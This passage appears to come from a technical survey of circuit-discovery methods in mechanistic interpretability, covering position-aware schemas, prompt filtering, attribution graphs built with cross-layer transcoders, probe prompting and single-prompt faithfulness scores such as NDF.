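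Ignoring position doesn't solve the problem either. Adding up an edge's scores over all positions lets positive and negative scores cancel out, and it favours edges that matter a little at many positions over edges that matter a lot at one. Haklay and colleagues found that this second effect changed 17.5% of the top 1% of edges on IOI, about as many as cancellation did. In a control that varied only the sample of prompts, 3.6% changed.

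Their solution is a *schema*, which divides every prompt into the same sequence of labelled *spans*, stretches of consecutive tokens that play the same role. Here is a schema that fits both sentences:

| Span | Template prompt | Generated prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | When | The argument between |
| Indirect object | Mary | Alice |
| Link | and | and |
| Subject | John | Tom |
| Event | went to the store, | ended when |
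| Subject again | John | Tom |
| Action | gave a drink | apologised |
| Last word | to | to |

The method then treats every prompt as if it had one position per span, eight in this case. This gives an *abstract graph* that is the same for all prompts. An edge $e$ in this graph runs from component $u$ at span $s_1$ to component $v$ at span $s_2$. In a real prompt $x$, it stands for every edge between the same two components that starts in the first span and ends in the second:

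$$f_x(e) = \{(u_i, v_j) : i \in s_1,\ j \in s_2\}$$

Here $i$ and $j$ are token positions. The score of an abstract edge is the sum of the scores of the real edges it stands for, averaged over the dataset $D$:

$$g_S(e) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\ \sum_{e'\in f_x(e)} g_x(e')$$

As a made-up example, an edge within the opening span might score 0.2 at "When" in the first prompt. In the second prompt, it might score 0.5 at "The", −0.1 at "argument" and 0 at "between", for a total of 0.4. The average over the two prompts is then 0.3. Scores can still cancel out within a span, so a schema with long spans brings back some of the original problem.

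After choosing the best abstract edges, Haklay and colleagues translate them back into real edges for each prompt and disable everything else. The same abstract circuit therefore contains more real edges in prompts with longer spans, and they report the average size.

Their method also scores attention between positions by estimating what would happen if a head received counterfactual information from one particular earlier token. On one set of IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, this increases the number of edges to search from roughly 32,500 to about 593,000. But the resulting circuits are smaller. On the task about the years of a war, they had orders of magnitude fewer edges than equally faithful circuits that ignore position.

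### Having a model write the schema

Writing a good schema takes knowledge of both the dataset and the model being studied, so Haklay and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet do it. Claude wrote one schema for each of three samples of five prompts, then merged them into one. If it could not apply the merged schema to at least 80% of these prompts, it started again. Claude then labelled the spans in each prompt in the dataset separately. A program checked that each token belonged to exactly one span and that the spans were in the right order, and reported any mistakes to Claude. The researchers dropped the prompts that still failed and accepted a run only if at least 90% of prompts had passed.

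In a second version, Claude also saw marks on the tokens that most influenced the studied model's answer, according to the gradients. On the task about years, the marks led Claude to separate the century from the last two digits, as a human-made schema did, instead of putting all four digits in one span.

Schemas made with the marks led to circuits about as faithful as those from human-made schemas. On IOI in Llama-3-8B they did slightly better, possibly because the human schema was designed for GPT-2 small. On a test of gender bias, the two were also comparable in the main comparison, but across repeated runs the circuits from the human schema generally matched the model's top answer best.

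Label quality varied more than these results suggest. For these comparisons, the researchers used the best of three runs for each setting. In those runs, at least 92% of prompts passed the automatic check, and a person agreed with 81.5% to 100% of the labels. In the worst run, only 48% of prompts passed.

The bigger limitation is that the test prompts varied little. IOI used 15 frames, the task about years used one, and the gender bias prompts used 33 sentence patterns. The results show that a schema can handle spans of different lengths, but not that it can handle the prompts a language model writes when asked for variety.

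Order is a particular problem because every prompt must have the same spans in the same order. In "Tom had upset Alice, so the next day Tom apologised to", the subject comes before the indirect object, so it needs a different schema from the sentence about the argument. Haklay and colleagues had to split IOI into two datasets for this reason. One schema could cover both orders if it put the two names in a single span, but that would mix signals the circuit must keep separate. A freely worded set might need many schemas, with only a few prompts for each.

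### How varied are generated prompts?

Generated sentences can use different words and still have the same grammatical structure. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) replaced each word with its part of speech and searched for sequences that recur. For example, "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" have the same sequence of parts of speech, but the only word they share is "a". They call these recurring sequences *syntactic templates*, though unlike task templates, nobody designs them.

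In one study, OLMo-7B Instruct, an open model with public training data, wrote synthetic textbook passages, stories and blog posts, and 99.1% of them contained at least one of the most common six-word patterns. The share was 82.6% when the model continued passages from its training data. Part of this gap may come from longer texts having more chances to contain a pattern. The rates per word were closer, at 0.014 patterns for the synthetic texts and 0.012 for the continuations.

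Raising the randomness of a model's output barely increased its variety. In summaries of film reviews, the share of texts with a common pattern stayed between 95.8% and 97.8% across all the sampling settings tested.

Shaib and colleagues also found that 76% of the patterns in model-written text occur in the training data, compared with 35% for human-written text. If the model being studied was trained on similar web text, its training data probably also contains many examples of the sentence patterns a generator uses most. Model-written prompts may resemble ordinary text more than IOI sentences do, but they will cover its common forms much better than its unusual ones.

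The patterns differ between models, so drawing prompts from several generators should add some variety. *PERSONA* (2026) found that personality vectors for LLaMA-3-8B worked about equally well whichever model wrote the prompts, including small open models. The choice of generator may matter more for circuits than for broad traits, where differences in wording average out, because Wu and colleagues found that circuits can change with the sentence frame.

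Reusing one request can also make the generated prompts alike. *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* (2025) used one template to prompt GPT-4o about 135 emotions, changing only the emotion. The template asked for 20 scenarios of at least four sentences that never use the word for the emotion. The study added some variety by also asking for first-person stories by men and by women.

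When prompts vary more in wording, the studied model may handle them with different mechanisms, and existing search methods can merge those mechanisms into a single circuit. Rai and colleagues showed this kind of merging by mixing two tasks. A merged circuit might score well on average without describing how the model handles any one prompt.

### What the "solved" filter removes

The last filter keeps only prompts that the studied model gets right, because if the model can't do a task, there is no successful computation to explain. When Haklay and colleagues used this filter for IOI, Llama-3-8B answered only about 72% of the prompts correctly, so more than a quarter were removed. The generated prompts that fail are probably the longer and stranger ones, so the filter removes some of the variety that the generator was supposed to add.

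Dropping the prompts that a model gets wrong can also hide how it goes wrong. *Failure by Interference* (2025) argues that language models make mistakes with closing brackets when faulty mechanisms outweigh sound ones. For its baseline, the paper searched for circuits using only prompts that the model got right. On those prompts the sound mechanisms outweigh the faulty ones, so the circuit may leave out the faulty ones.

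Haklay and colleagues did the opposite in their test of gender bias. One of their prompts reads "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them", followed by "The pronoun she refers to the". The correct answer is the doctor, but Llama-3-8B chose the stereotypical answer on 65% of prompts like this. The researchers kept only those prompts, to find the components behind the bias. Small circuits often gave the right answer, and the biased answers took over only as the researchers added more edges. They suggest that some components push towards both answers.

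Filtering out prompts that the model gets wrong is part of the definition of the behaviour, so researchers should report how many prompts they removed and keep the rejected ones to test the circuit on the model's errors.

### Automatic checks before the search

Some of these filters are now available as software. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that *CircuitKIT* runs on imported datasets before it starts a search. It checks whether the two prompts in each pair have the same number of tokens, whether the answers are single tokens, and whether any pairs repeat. It also tests whether the studied model answers correctly often enough and whether the gap in logits is large enough to measure. The dataset is rated green, yellow (the search may be noisy) or red (unsuitable), with a suggested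 fix for each problem.

*CircuitKIT* can also write the counterfactuals, mostly by rule instead of with a language model. It can swap a name for another of the same type, replace a word with another of the same part of speech, or reverse who does what to whom. Two other methods, paraphrasing and adding an irrelevant sentence, leave the answer unchanged, so they are useful for testing a finished circuit but not for finding one. If someone uses them for the search, the software warns that the two prompts don't differ in any way that matters. Seth and colleagues say the rules may not produce any change in prompts about safety, and recommend that users write their own counterfactuals for those prompts.

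Most of these checks concern the form of the prompts and the model's behaviour. The umbrella pair could well pass them because it has equal lengths, single-token answers and no duplicates, and no check covers whether Alice can return her own umbrella to Tom.

Seth and colleagues tried the software on 334 rows of harmful and harmless requests to find the circuit that makes Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct refuse. The length check removed 69 rows, about a fifth. The resulting circuit recovered 85% of the refusal behaviour when the rest of the model received values from the counterfactual prompts, but it leaned towards complying with harmful requests when they set the rest to zero.

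They then reworded the prompts to see whether the circuit would still work. Its score did not change, but the software rejected every variant with a different number of tokens, so the test covered only rewordings of the same length.

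## How does an attribution graph explain a single prompt?

Studying one prompt at a time removes the need to align many prompts and the risk of merging different mechanisms into one circuit. But a single prompt has no counterfactual to compare against, so the method needs another way to separate the computation behind the behaviour from the processing the model applies to any English sentence.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Anthropic researchers built for single prompts. It produces an *attribution graph*, which shows how the features active on one prompt influence one another and the chosen output. The researchers developed the method on an 18-layer research model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) then applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language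 Model*.

The introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". A person would first recall that Dallas is in Texas, then that Austin is its capital. Haiku might do the same, or it might have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin from its training text, and the output would be the same either way.

### Swapping the MLP layers for features

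The sparse autoencoders that Marks and colleagues used break an activation into features, but they don't show how an MLP turned earlier features into later ones. A *transcoder* learns to imitate the MLP itself. It takes the MLP's input, computes a few active features from it, and uses them to predict the MLP's output. In a *cross-layer transcoder*, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

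$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $\mathbf{a}^{\ell}$ holds the activations of the features that read from it, and $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}$ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU outputs zero below a threshold and leaves larger values unchanged. Training minimises the squared error of the predictions plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

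The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, about 235 of them active on an average token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. The largest for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, about 88 of them active, and an error of 11.5%. Training used about 16 billion tokens for the Haiku transcoder and 3 billion for the other. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a 2-million-feature transcoder for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, would take about 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip. A 5-million-feature transcoder for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model would take more than 3,800 hours. Researchers only need to do this training once per model, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) is an open library for it.

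Letting features span layers makes attribution graphs shorter. Models often strengthen the same information over several layers, which per-layer transcoders represent as a long chain of near-duplicate features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph collapses into features at layer 1. The per-layer graph also shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two reinforce each other through several layers. The cross-layer graph can't show this interaction, so it misdescribes the original model if the model works that way.

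Replacing all of a model's MLP layers with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*, which keeps the original attention layers. Ameisen and colleagues ran it on passages from the Pile and checked whether its most likely next token matched the original model's. They kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which removes the trivial cases. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement model matched on 50% of these tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still gives the figure as about 50%.

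### Making the model linear on one prompt

A stand-in that disagrees with the original model on half of such tokens is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. The researchers therefore build a *local replacement model* for each prompt, with two corrections. First, they add an error term at every token position and layer, equal to the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction. Second, they freeze the attention patterns (how much weight each head gives to each token) and the normalisation denominators (the numbers the model divides its activations by) at their values from the original model's run on the prompt.

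The local replacement model then reproduces every activation and logit of the original exactly. The error terms would make any transcoder match, so this is not evidence that the features are right. The local replacement model is useful because it makes influence between features linear. With its attention weights frozen, an attention head copies a fixed linear function of what it reads, and normalisation divides by a constant. The only nonlinear step left is the threshold inside each feature, so the input to a feature is a sum of contributions.

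The graph has nodes for the tokens of the prompt, the active features at each position, the error terms, and the logits of likely next tokens. The weight of the edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is the source's activation times a fixed weight:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{dec,\,s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\big)^{T}\, J_{c_s,\ell\,\to\,c_t,\ell_t}\; W_{enc,\,t}^{\ell_t}$$

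$W_{dec,\,s}$ is the vector that $s$ writes at a given layer, and $W_{enc,\,t}$ is the direction that $t$ reads. $J$ describes how the frozen model carries a vector from the source's position $c_s$ to the target's position $c_t$ through attention heads and the residual stream. The formula sums, over all the layers that $s$ writes to before $t$, how much of what $s$ writes arrives in the direction that $t$ reads. One backward pass gives all the edges into one target.

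Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a feature promoting the word "Austin" is active at the end of the Dallas prompt. A Texas feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5, so it contributes 3.0. A feature for naming a capital contributes 1.2, a Dallas feature 0.5, an error term 0.8 and another feature −0.5. The total is 5.0, which is the target's activation if it exceeds the threshold. The error term counts toward this total, but it has no incoming edges, so its contribution can't be traced further back.

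### Pruning, grouping and testing

Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges. To prune it, the researchers take the absolute value of each edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. In the example the absolute values add up to 6.0, so the Texas feature's share is 3.0 / 6.0 = 50%. If the "Austin" feature in turn supplies 40% of the input to the "Austin" logit, the Texas feature has an influence of 50% × 40% = 20% along this path. A direct edge from Texas to the logit worth 10% would raise that to 30%. If $A$ is the table of all these shares, a matrix sum adds up the influence over paths of every length:

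$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

By default, the researchers keep the nodes that account for the top 80% of influence on the logits, then drop weak edges. This typically leaves one in ten nodes and about one in 500 edges.

Two scores measure how much a graph leaves out. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens instead of an error term. The *completeness score*, which is more lenient, is the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens instead of errors, averaged over nodes weighted by their influence. For one prompt about an acronym, the default pruning left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70. Keeping 236 nodes raised completeness to 0.87, but that is a lot for a person to read.

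People then label each feature by reading passages in which it is active and looking at the words it promotes. They group features with similar roles into supernodes. On the Dallas prompt, these include "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Grouping leaves out differences that don't matter for this prompt. For example, one of the Texas features responds to text about law and government in the state.

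In the resulting graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. Both routes lead to "say Austin". Direct positive edges also run from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the two-step route coexists with a shortcut.

So far the graph describes only the replacement model. After fixing the features' labels and groups, Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by changing the same features in Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely changed "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" made Haiku complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

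The researchers also ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a matching group of "California" features. When they suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones instead, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is the best evidence for the intermediate step, because a memorised link from Dallas could not have produced that answer. Swaps to places that are not US states sometimes required a stronger intervention.

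In these intervention tests, the researchers keep attention patterns fixed, so a feature's direct effect on the next one is almost bound to match the graph, and that match doesn't count as evidence. The effects further along are informative, especially whether the output changes as predicted. The interventions are also crude. The researchers usually had to push features to negative multiples of their normal values because setting them to zero had too little effect, and in many cases they tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect.

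In broader checks on the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues disabled each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. They found a correlation of 0.72 between the influence the graph assigned to one feature over another and the actual effect. They then made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the resulting shifts in the two models pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction). The differences grew over the following layers, so a graph is better evidence for a single step than for a long chain of steps.

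### What takes the place of a template

Activation patching needs a counterfactual prompt because it measures the difference between two runs, whereas an edge in an attribution graph comes from one run. On the Dallas prompt, for example, the method divides the activation of the "say Austin" feature into the contributions that produced it. The method also doesn't average over prompts, so it doesn't need a set of prompts that pose the same problem and have aligned positions.

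The researcher still defines the task by choosing a target token. Here the graph traces back from the "Austin" logit, and choosing a different word on the same prompt would give a different graph. The graph shows what raised "Austin" without comparing it to a particular alternative, whereas a template study usually explains why the model prefers one answer to another, such as Mary to John.

The graph therefore includes features that a comparison with a counterfactual would have cancelled out, as happened when Marks and colleagues compared features with zero. When the prompt is an addition problem, for example, some features only raise the logits of numbers in general. Ameisen and colleagues use their judgement to leave these features out of their simplified diagrams, and suggest that comparing families of related prompts could be a more systematic way to exclude them.

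An attribution graph uses a feature dictionary in place of a task dataset. The graph explains a single prompt, but it still depends on billions of tokens of text, which the model's developers supply once, in advance, for all prompts. People learn what the "Texas" feature means by reading other passages that activate it. The dictionary also limits which concepts a graph can show, because any concept it lacks ends up in an error term.

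Finally, people's labels and groupings replace the variables of a high-level causal model. The researchers proposed a variable for the state in the Dallas prompt only after reading the features. In *Circuit Tracing*, they tried several automatic ways of grouping features and found none that covered every case. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which extends the method to Gemma 3 4B, an open model that also processes images, human experts again derive the final circuit.

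These labels are hard to check, except in arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues ran Haiku on all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with numbers from 0 to 99, which showed exactly when each feature is active. This exposed numerous mistakes in the labels they had written from reading passages. They had labeled one feature as detecting any sum ending in 5, but it detects only the addition of a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They suspect that the errors are worse for less clear-cut concepts, such as the many kinds of refusal.

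Language models may be able to do some of the labelling. *ADAG* tested descriptions of groups by having a language model use them to predict which words in the prompts each group depends on and which outputs it promotes. For eight groups on the capitals task in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, human-written and model-written descriptions predicted the words about equally well (average correlations of 0.78 and 0.77), but the model-written ones predicted the outputs better (0.81 against 0.65). Because a language model did the scoring, it may favour model-written descriptions.

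### When the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is a rough impression based on prompts they chose themselves, so the share could be quite different for randomly chosen text. The published examples are successes, which show that a mechanism like the two-step route can occur, but not that Haiku usually answers such questions that way.

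It can also be unclear why an attribution graph lacks an expected feature. The researchers found features for the last word of a line before Haiku had written the line in only about half of its rhyming couplets. In the others, either Haiku didn't plan the word or the transcoder has no feature for it.

The most basic limitation of an attribution graph is that it treats attention as frozen. Haiku completes the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces this answer to the earlier word "Sally", but not to the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt" that made the model attend to it. Earlier work on induction heads could explain that match, so the graph explains less than that work did in this case.

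Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph attributes the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(b)" but leaves out how the model identified 1945 as correct. In indirect object identification (IOI), too, much of the computation determines which name the heads attend to.

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had already worked on this problem in GPT-2 small, in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*. They also used transcoders and frozen attention to make the computation linear, then explained the important attention scores. A head's score for a pair of tokens is a sum over pairs of features, one from each token. In a text that repeats "WebM", the model predicts "M" after the second "Web". They traced the attention behind this prediction to a "Web" feature at the current token and a feature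 at the earlier "M" that is active when the previous token is "Web".

The drawback is that there are so many pairs. With 235 active features at each position, as in Haiku, a single score splits into more than 55,000 terms, and a long prompt has many scores in every head. Ameisen and colleagues say that finding a better way to handle attention is one of the most important directions for future work.

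Error terms can also make a graph useless. The researchers could not trace why Haiku refused a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. On an ordinary prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", the graph for the 18-layer model had a replacement score of 0.61, so about 39% of the traced influence began in error terms.

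Newer transcoders have only slightly lower errors. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compared four designs on 100 prompts. The best reached an average replacement score of 0.617 and a completeness of 0.902, which were 0.04 and 0.008 higher than those of a per-layer design with the same number of active features. Per-layer transcoders may be good enough for many purposes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used them to build graphs for the open Qwen-3 models. This took from a few seconds for the smallest model to a minute or two for the one with 14 billion parameters.

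The graphs also contain only active features, although a feature's inactivity can matter too. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, but features for familiar names switch them off. A graph for a question about Michael Jordan therefore wouldn't show them. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looking at features that were active in at least one of the pair. They expect to need such pairs often, which brings back the counterfactual prompt in a different role.

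### From one graph to many prompts

A graph for one prompt doesn't show whether the same mechanism handles other prompts, and it isn't yet a causal model of a task. Comparing many graphs is hard because a large dictionary often splits one concept into many narrow features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during". No feature was active on all twelve, although each prompt had features that promote the word, so comparing the graphs feature by feature would suggest twelve different mechanisms.

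Sometimes a difference in features does seem to reflect a real difference. In Ge and colleagues' analysis of IOI, prompts with the two name orders used the same kinds of attention heads but completely different features. When the right answer comes after "and", as in "When John and Mary went to the store", the model uses a feature for a name in that position. When the answer comes first, that feature is on the wrong name, and the model instead relies on a feature for the main person or thing in the text. A search over heads groups the two cases together. Ge and colleagues studied one example of each order and call their account non-rigorous, so it needs testing on more prompts.

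One way to get beyond single prompts is to use the transcoder's weights directly. If a source feature writes along the direction that a later feature reads, the two have a connection on any prompt:

$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell \in L_{st}} W_{dec}^{s,\ell},\; W_{enc}^{t} \Big\rangle$$

Here $L_{st}$ is the set of layers from the source's layer up to the one before the target's. The difficulty is *interference*. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so almost every pair has some connection, even pairs that are never active together. Many of the very largest positive weights in the 18-layer model connected features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens. Such a connection never affects what the model does.

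Ameisen and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each weight by how active the source is when the target is active:

$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\, a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\; V_{st}$$

If the two features are never active together, the numerator is zero and the connection disappears. For a feature that promotes the names of games, this moved many more interpretable connections to the top of the list. But it also removes real connections in which one feature reliably suppresses another, because those features are rarely active together. That would hide the link between familiar names and "can't answer". The formula also inflates tiny weights between features that often occur together, and it leaves out everything that passes through attention.

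The weights were clearest when the researchers kept only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 addition prompts. On 36 + 59, separate paths in Haiku compute the approximate size of the sum and its last digit. The weights show the same structure for other sums. For example, features for adding 6 to 9 and 7 to 8 both feed a feature for numbers ending in 5. The results of interventions were mostly consistent with this structure. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last digit. Suppressing the 9 gave 91, not the 92 predicted by the same reasoning. Most of these connections were hard to interpret without a narrow set of prompts that share one frame, so the best global result still came from a template.

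### Probe prompts

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, use extra prompts to decide what the features in a graph do. They build the graph for a prompt, such as the one about Dallas, in Gemma 2 2B, using a public transcoder with about 2.5 million features. A language model picks out the main concepts and writes four or five *probe prompts* with a similar structure but different content, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". They then record where in the probes each graph feature is most active.

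Fixed rules sort features into detectors for one word, detectors for a family of related words, features for relationships, and features that promote a word. For example, one feature is classified as promoting "capital" because on the probe prompts it peaks on "is", "the" and "as", always just before "capital". On the original prompt it peaks on "is", which could also mean that it detects "is". Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

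Automatic grouping put 458 of the 1,182 features in the Dallas graph into eight supernodes, with a completeness of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A human-made version on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring such graphs, has 21 features in five supernodes and scores 0.70 and 0.30. The automatic version scores higher on both measures partly because it keeps over twenty times as many features.

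Birardi and Paulo tested the labels by swapping entities, much as Lindsey and colleagues swapped Texas for California. They suppressed the features for one state, amplified those for another, and checked whether Gemma named the second state's capital. They did the same for three other kinds of question, with 44,596 interventions in all. As a control, they swapped the same number of randomly chosen features in the same layers.

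| Question | Pairs | Labelled features redirect the answer | Random features redirect the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a work's painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

Each pair was tested with seven combinations of the city, state and capital features (or their equivalents) at several strengths, and only the best result counted. The random control was scored in a similar way, so this selection doesn't explain the gap. However, one of the combinations changes only the features for the answer, and amplifying "Sacramento" features may produce "Sacramento" without involving the state. The results therefore show that the labels match what the features do, but not that the model answers in two steps.

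In a comparison on 49 states, with Dallas as the target each time, the automatic groups redirected the answer in 40 cases and the human-made groups in 38. Swapping the features with the greatest influence in the graph, regardless of label, worked in at most 6 cases, so influence alone isn't enough to find the features that matter for a swap. The researchers let attention change during these interventions, which makes the successes stronger evidence than if they had frozen it.

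### Comparing shapes and comparing answers

*ADAG* compares features across prompts by their effects. Its features are the original model's MLP neurons, so it doesn't need a trained transcoder. For each prompt, it records how much each input word contributed to a neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to the five most likely outputs. It groups two neurons if both sets of contributions are similar on the prompts where both neurons appear. It scores a pair at zero when their effects on the output are opposed, so it shouldn't group a neuron that promotes "Austin" with one that suppresses it. It still needs a set of related prompts, and a person chooses the number of groups.

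Attribution graphs can also be compared by structure alone, without considering what the features mean. "Texas" connects to "Austin" both directly and through "say Austin", forming a *feedforward loop*, a pattern also found in gene networks. Biologists look for such *motifs* by counting every way that three nodes can connect and comparing the counts with those in randomly rewired networks. The same method works on attribution graphs of any prompt or model. Feedforward loops are very common in graphs for all kinds of task, from arithmetic to refusals. This is unsurprising, since whatever a feature writes stays in the residual stream, where later features can read it directly as well as through an intermediate feature. Motif counts could flag an unusual graph for closer inspection, but two graphs with the same counts may have nothing else in common.

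Even for a single prompt, an attribution graph explains only one chosen word, although the model could have continued in many ways. Cho and colleagues address this by clustering 500 sampled answers by both meaning and mechanism. They represent the mechanism behind each answer with an attribution vector, which holds the average effect of every active feature in the prompt on the words of that answer.

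When asked "Who sang the song 'If god was one of us?'", Qwen3-8B named many different artists, most of them made up. At the coarsest level, its answers fell into three clusters that differed in style rather than by artist. One contained plain sentences about a solo singer, another had the song title in bold, and the third described bands and their members. A graph for one artist's name would not have shown that the answers split mainly by format.

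To test the clusters, Cho and colleagues strengthened or weakened the features behind a typical answer in each one and measured whether the model then favoured that cluster's answers more or less. The correlation between the size of the change and the effect was 0.20 to 0.39, depending on the settings. It was 0.10 to 0.23 with features from a randomly chosen answer in the same cluster, and close to zero when they clustered by meaning alone. These correlations are modest, but the comparison with a random answer is directly relevant to attribution graphs. In one cluster of answers about who paid for a television show, strengthening the typical answer's features raised the logits of ten other answers by 0.60 on average, compared with 0.07 for a randomly chosen answer's features.

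## Can a single prompt be traced without a replacement model?

An attribution graph depends on a trained transcoder and omits any influence the transcoder fails to capture. Researchers can avoid this by tracing a prompt through the model's own attention heads, MLPs and connections. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) did this for Llama 2 with one run of the model per prediction, keeping only the most important nodes and edges. The method needs neither patching nor a template, so it works on any text. Some heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, were important overall, while some other components specialised in domains such as code.

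Later methods try to extract more information from a single prompt. *Query Circuits* looks for a small set of edges that can reproduce the model's answer, and ACC++ explains why attention heads attend where they do.

### A faithfulness score for one question

In *Query Circuits*, Tung-Yu Wu and Fazl Barez apply EAP-IG, an existing circuit search method, to one prompt at a time. EAP-IG estimates each edge's importance from gradients at several steps between a counterfactual prompt and the original.

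Tracing a single prompt this way needs no replacement model, but it still needs a counterfactual, which Wu and Barez call a *corrupted query*. For IOI, they replace the repeated name with a third name. For MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, they keep the four options but replace the question with "Which is the most possible answer?". The circuit they find therefore contains edges that relate the question to the options. They argue that only relabelling the options, from letters to numbers, would produce a circuit containing mostly edges for matching labels.

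Everything outside the circuit takes its value from the corrupted query, so an empty circuit scores the same as the full model does on that query. The usual faithfulness score becomes

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_C(q) - m_M(q')}{m_M(q) - m_M(q')}$$

where $q$ is the query, $q'$ is its corrupted version, and $m_C$ and $m_M$ are the scores of the circuit and the model. On IOI, the model strongly prefers one name on $q$ and has no reason to on $q'$, so the denominator is large. On exam questions, the model may do about equally well on both, either because it doesn't know the answer or because it tends to favour a particular option.

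On one marketing question, a circuit with 5,000 edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has a faithfulness of about 2.2, more than twice the perfect score of 1. Answers are scored as the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones. The model scores −0.04 on the question and −0.16 on the corrupted version, and the circuit scores 0.10. Faithfulness divides the circuit's gain over the corrupted score by the model's gain, which gives 0.26 / 0.12. But the circuit describes the model poorly here, because it favours the correct option and the model doesn't. On another marketing question, the model scores higher on the corrupted version (0.39) than on the original (0.17), which makes the denominator negative.

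Wu and colleagues found the same weakness on subject–verb agreement. To avoid it, Wu and Barez replace the score with *normalized deviation faithfulness* (NDF):

$$\text{NDF} = 1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{m_M(q) - m_C(q)}{m_M(q) - m_M(q')}\right|,\; 1\right)$$

The numerator is now the distance between the model and the circuit, in either direction, and the score always lies between 0 and 1. In the marketing example, the distance is 0.14 and the gap between the two versions of the question is 0.12. The ratio is above 1, so the NDF is 0.

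NDF is bounded, but it still depends on the gap. On a third marketing question the gap is 0.43, so a circuit that differed from the model by the same 0.14 would score 0.67. Because scores can't be negative, bad circuits average above 0. Random circuits average about 0.1 to 0.2 on multiple-choice questions, so that range is the baseline for any MMLU result.

### Ten candidate circuits for one question

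Wu and Barez used the standard search to find circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small, with a budget of 1,000 of the model's 32,491 edges. Circuits for single prompts recovered less than 50% of the model's performance on average, while the circuit for the whole dataset recovered about 65%. One might expect the opposite, since a circuit for a single prompt has less to do.

Two reasons have been given for why EAP-IG works poorly on a single prompt. Gradients on one prompt are noisy, and there are no other prompts to average out edges that score high by accident. EAP-IG also scores each edge separately, although edges work in combination. On astronomy questions in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, it needed about 100,000 edges, a quarter of the model's total, just to beat random selection. Using more steps, up to 1,000, didn't help.

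They also noticed that a circuit found on a paraphrase can work on the original prompt even when the original's own circuit fails. *Best-of-N sampling* makes use of this:

1. Write several paraphrases of the query. The main experiments use nine.
2. Score every edge separately on the original and on each paraphrase.
3. Build one circuit of the chosen size from each set of scores, which gives ten circuits.
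4. Run all ten on the original query and keep the one with the highest NDF.

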